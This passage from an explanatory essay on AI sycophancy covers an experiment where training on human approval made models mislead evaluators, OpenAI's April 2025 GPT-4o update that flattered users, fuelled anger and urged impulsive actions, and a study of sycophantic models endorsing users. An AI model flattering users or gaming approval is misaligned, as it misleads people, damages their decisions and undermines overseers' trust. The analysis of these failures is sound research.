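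The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. But they had little time, and the models were small by today's standards. The programming experiment also used an artificial reward instead of a learned one. The results still show that a higher human approval rate can be poor evidence of improvement, and most of the win rates for RLHF and DPO measure approval.

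When Wen and colleagues used the same training method but rewarded actual correctness, the answers became more accurate, and wrong ones misled people far less often. This remedy needs a known right answer, which open-ended requests rarely have.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI ran into these problems in ChatGPT when it updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

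The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable replies. Meta's experiment with heart reactions had a similar trade-off.

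The update did well in OpenAI's pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. User ratings therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers to give feedback before launches.

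### Immediate approval and considered intent

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither that account nor its second one reports a measured effect of this change.

Users may judge a reply differently when they first read it than after they see where it led. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend may want support now but, on reflection, want to keep the friendship. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI sycophancy, describes experiments by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. In a study of 2,405 participants, those who talked once with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize.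 They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again.

That last result is a problem for using long-term satisfaction as a reward. If a developer measures satisfaction by whether people come back, which was Meta's reason for choosing hearts, the reward could favour the same flattery as a thumbs-up. A measure of considered intent has to depend on what happened to the user after the reply, or at least on what they now understand.

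Such feedback is slow and incomplete. The customer who signs the contract may not learn for a year whether the explanation of the renewal clause was good, and may then blame the supplier or never connect the extra bill with the answer. Good advice can also turn out badly by chance. A developer could get some of the benefit much sooner by having people read the answer and then asking them when they would have to cancel, instead of whether they liked the answer.
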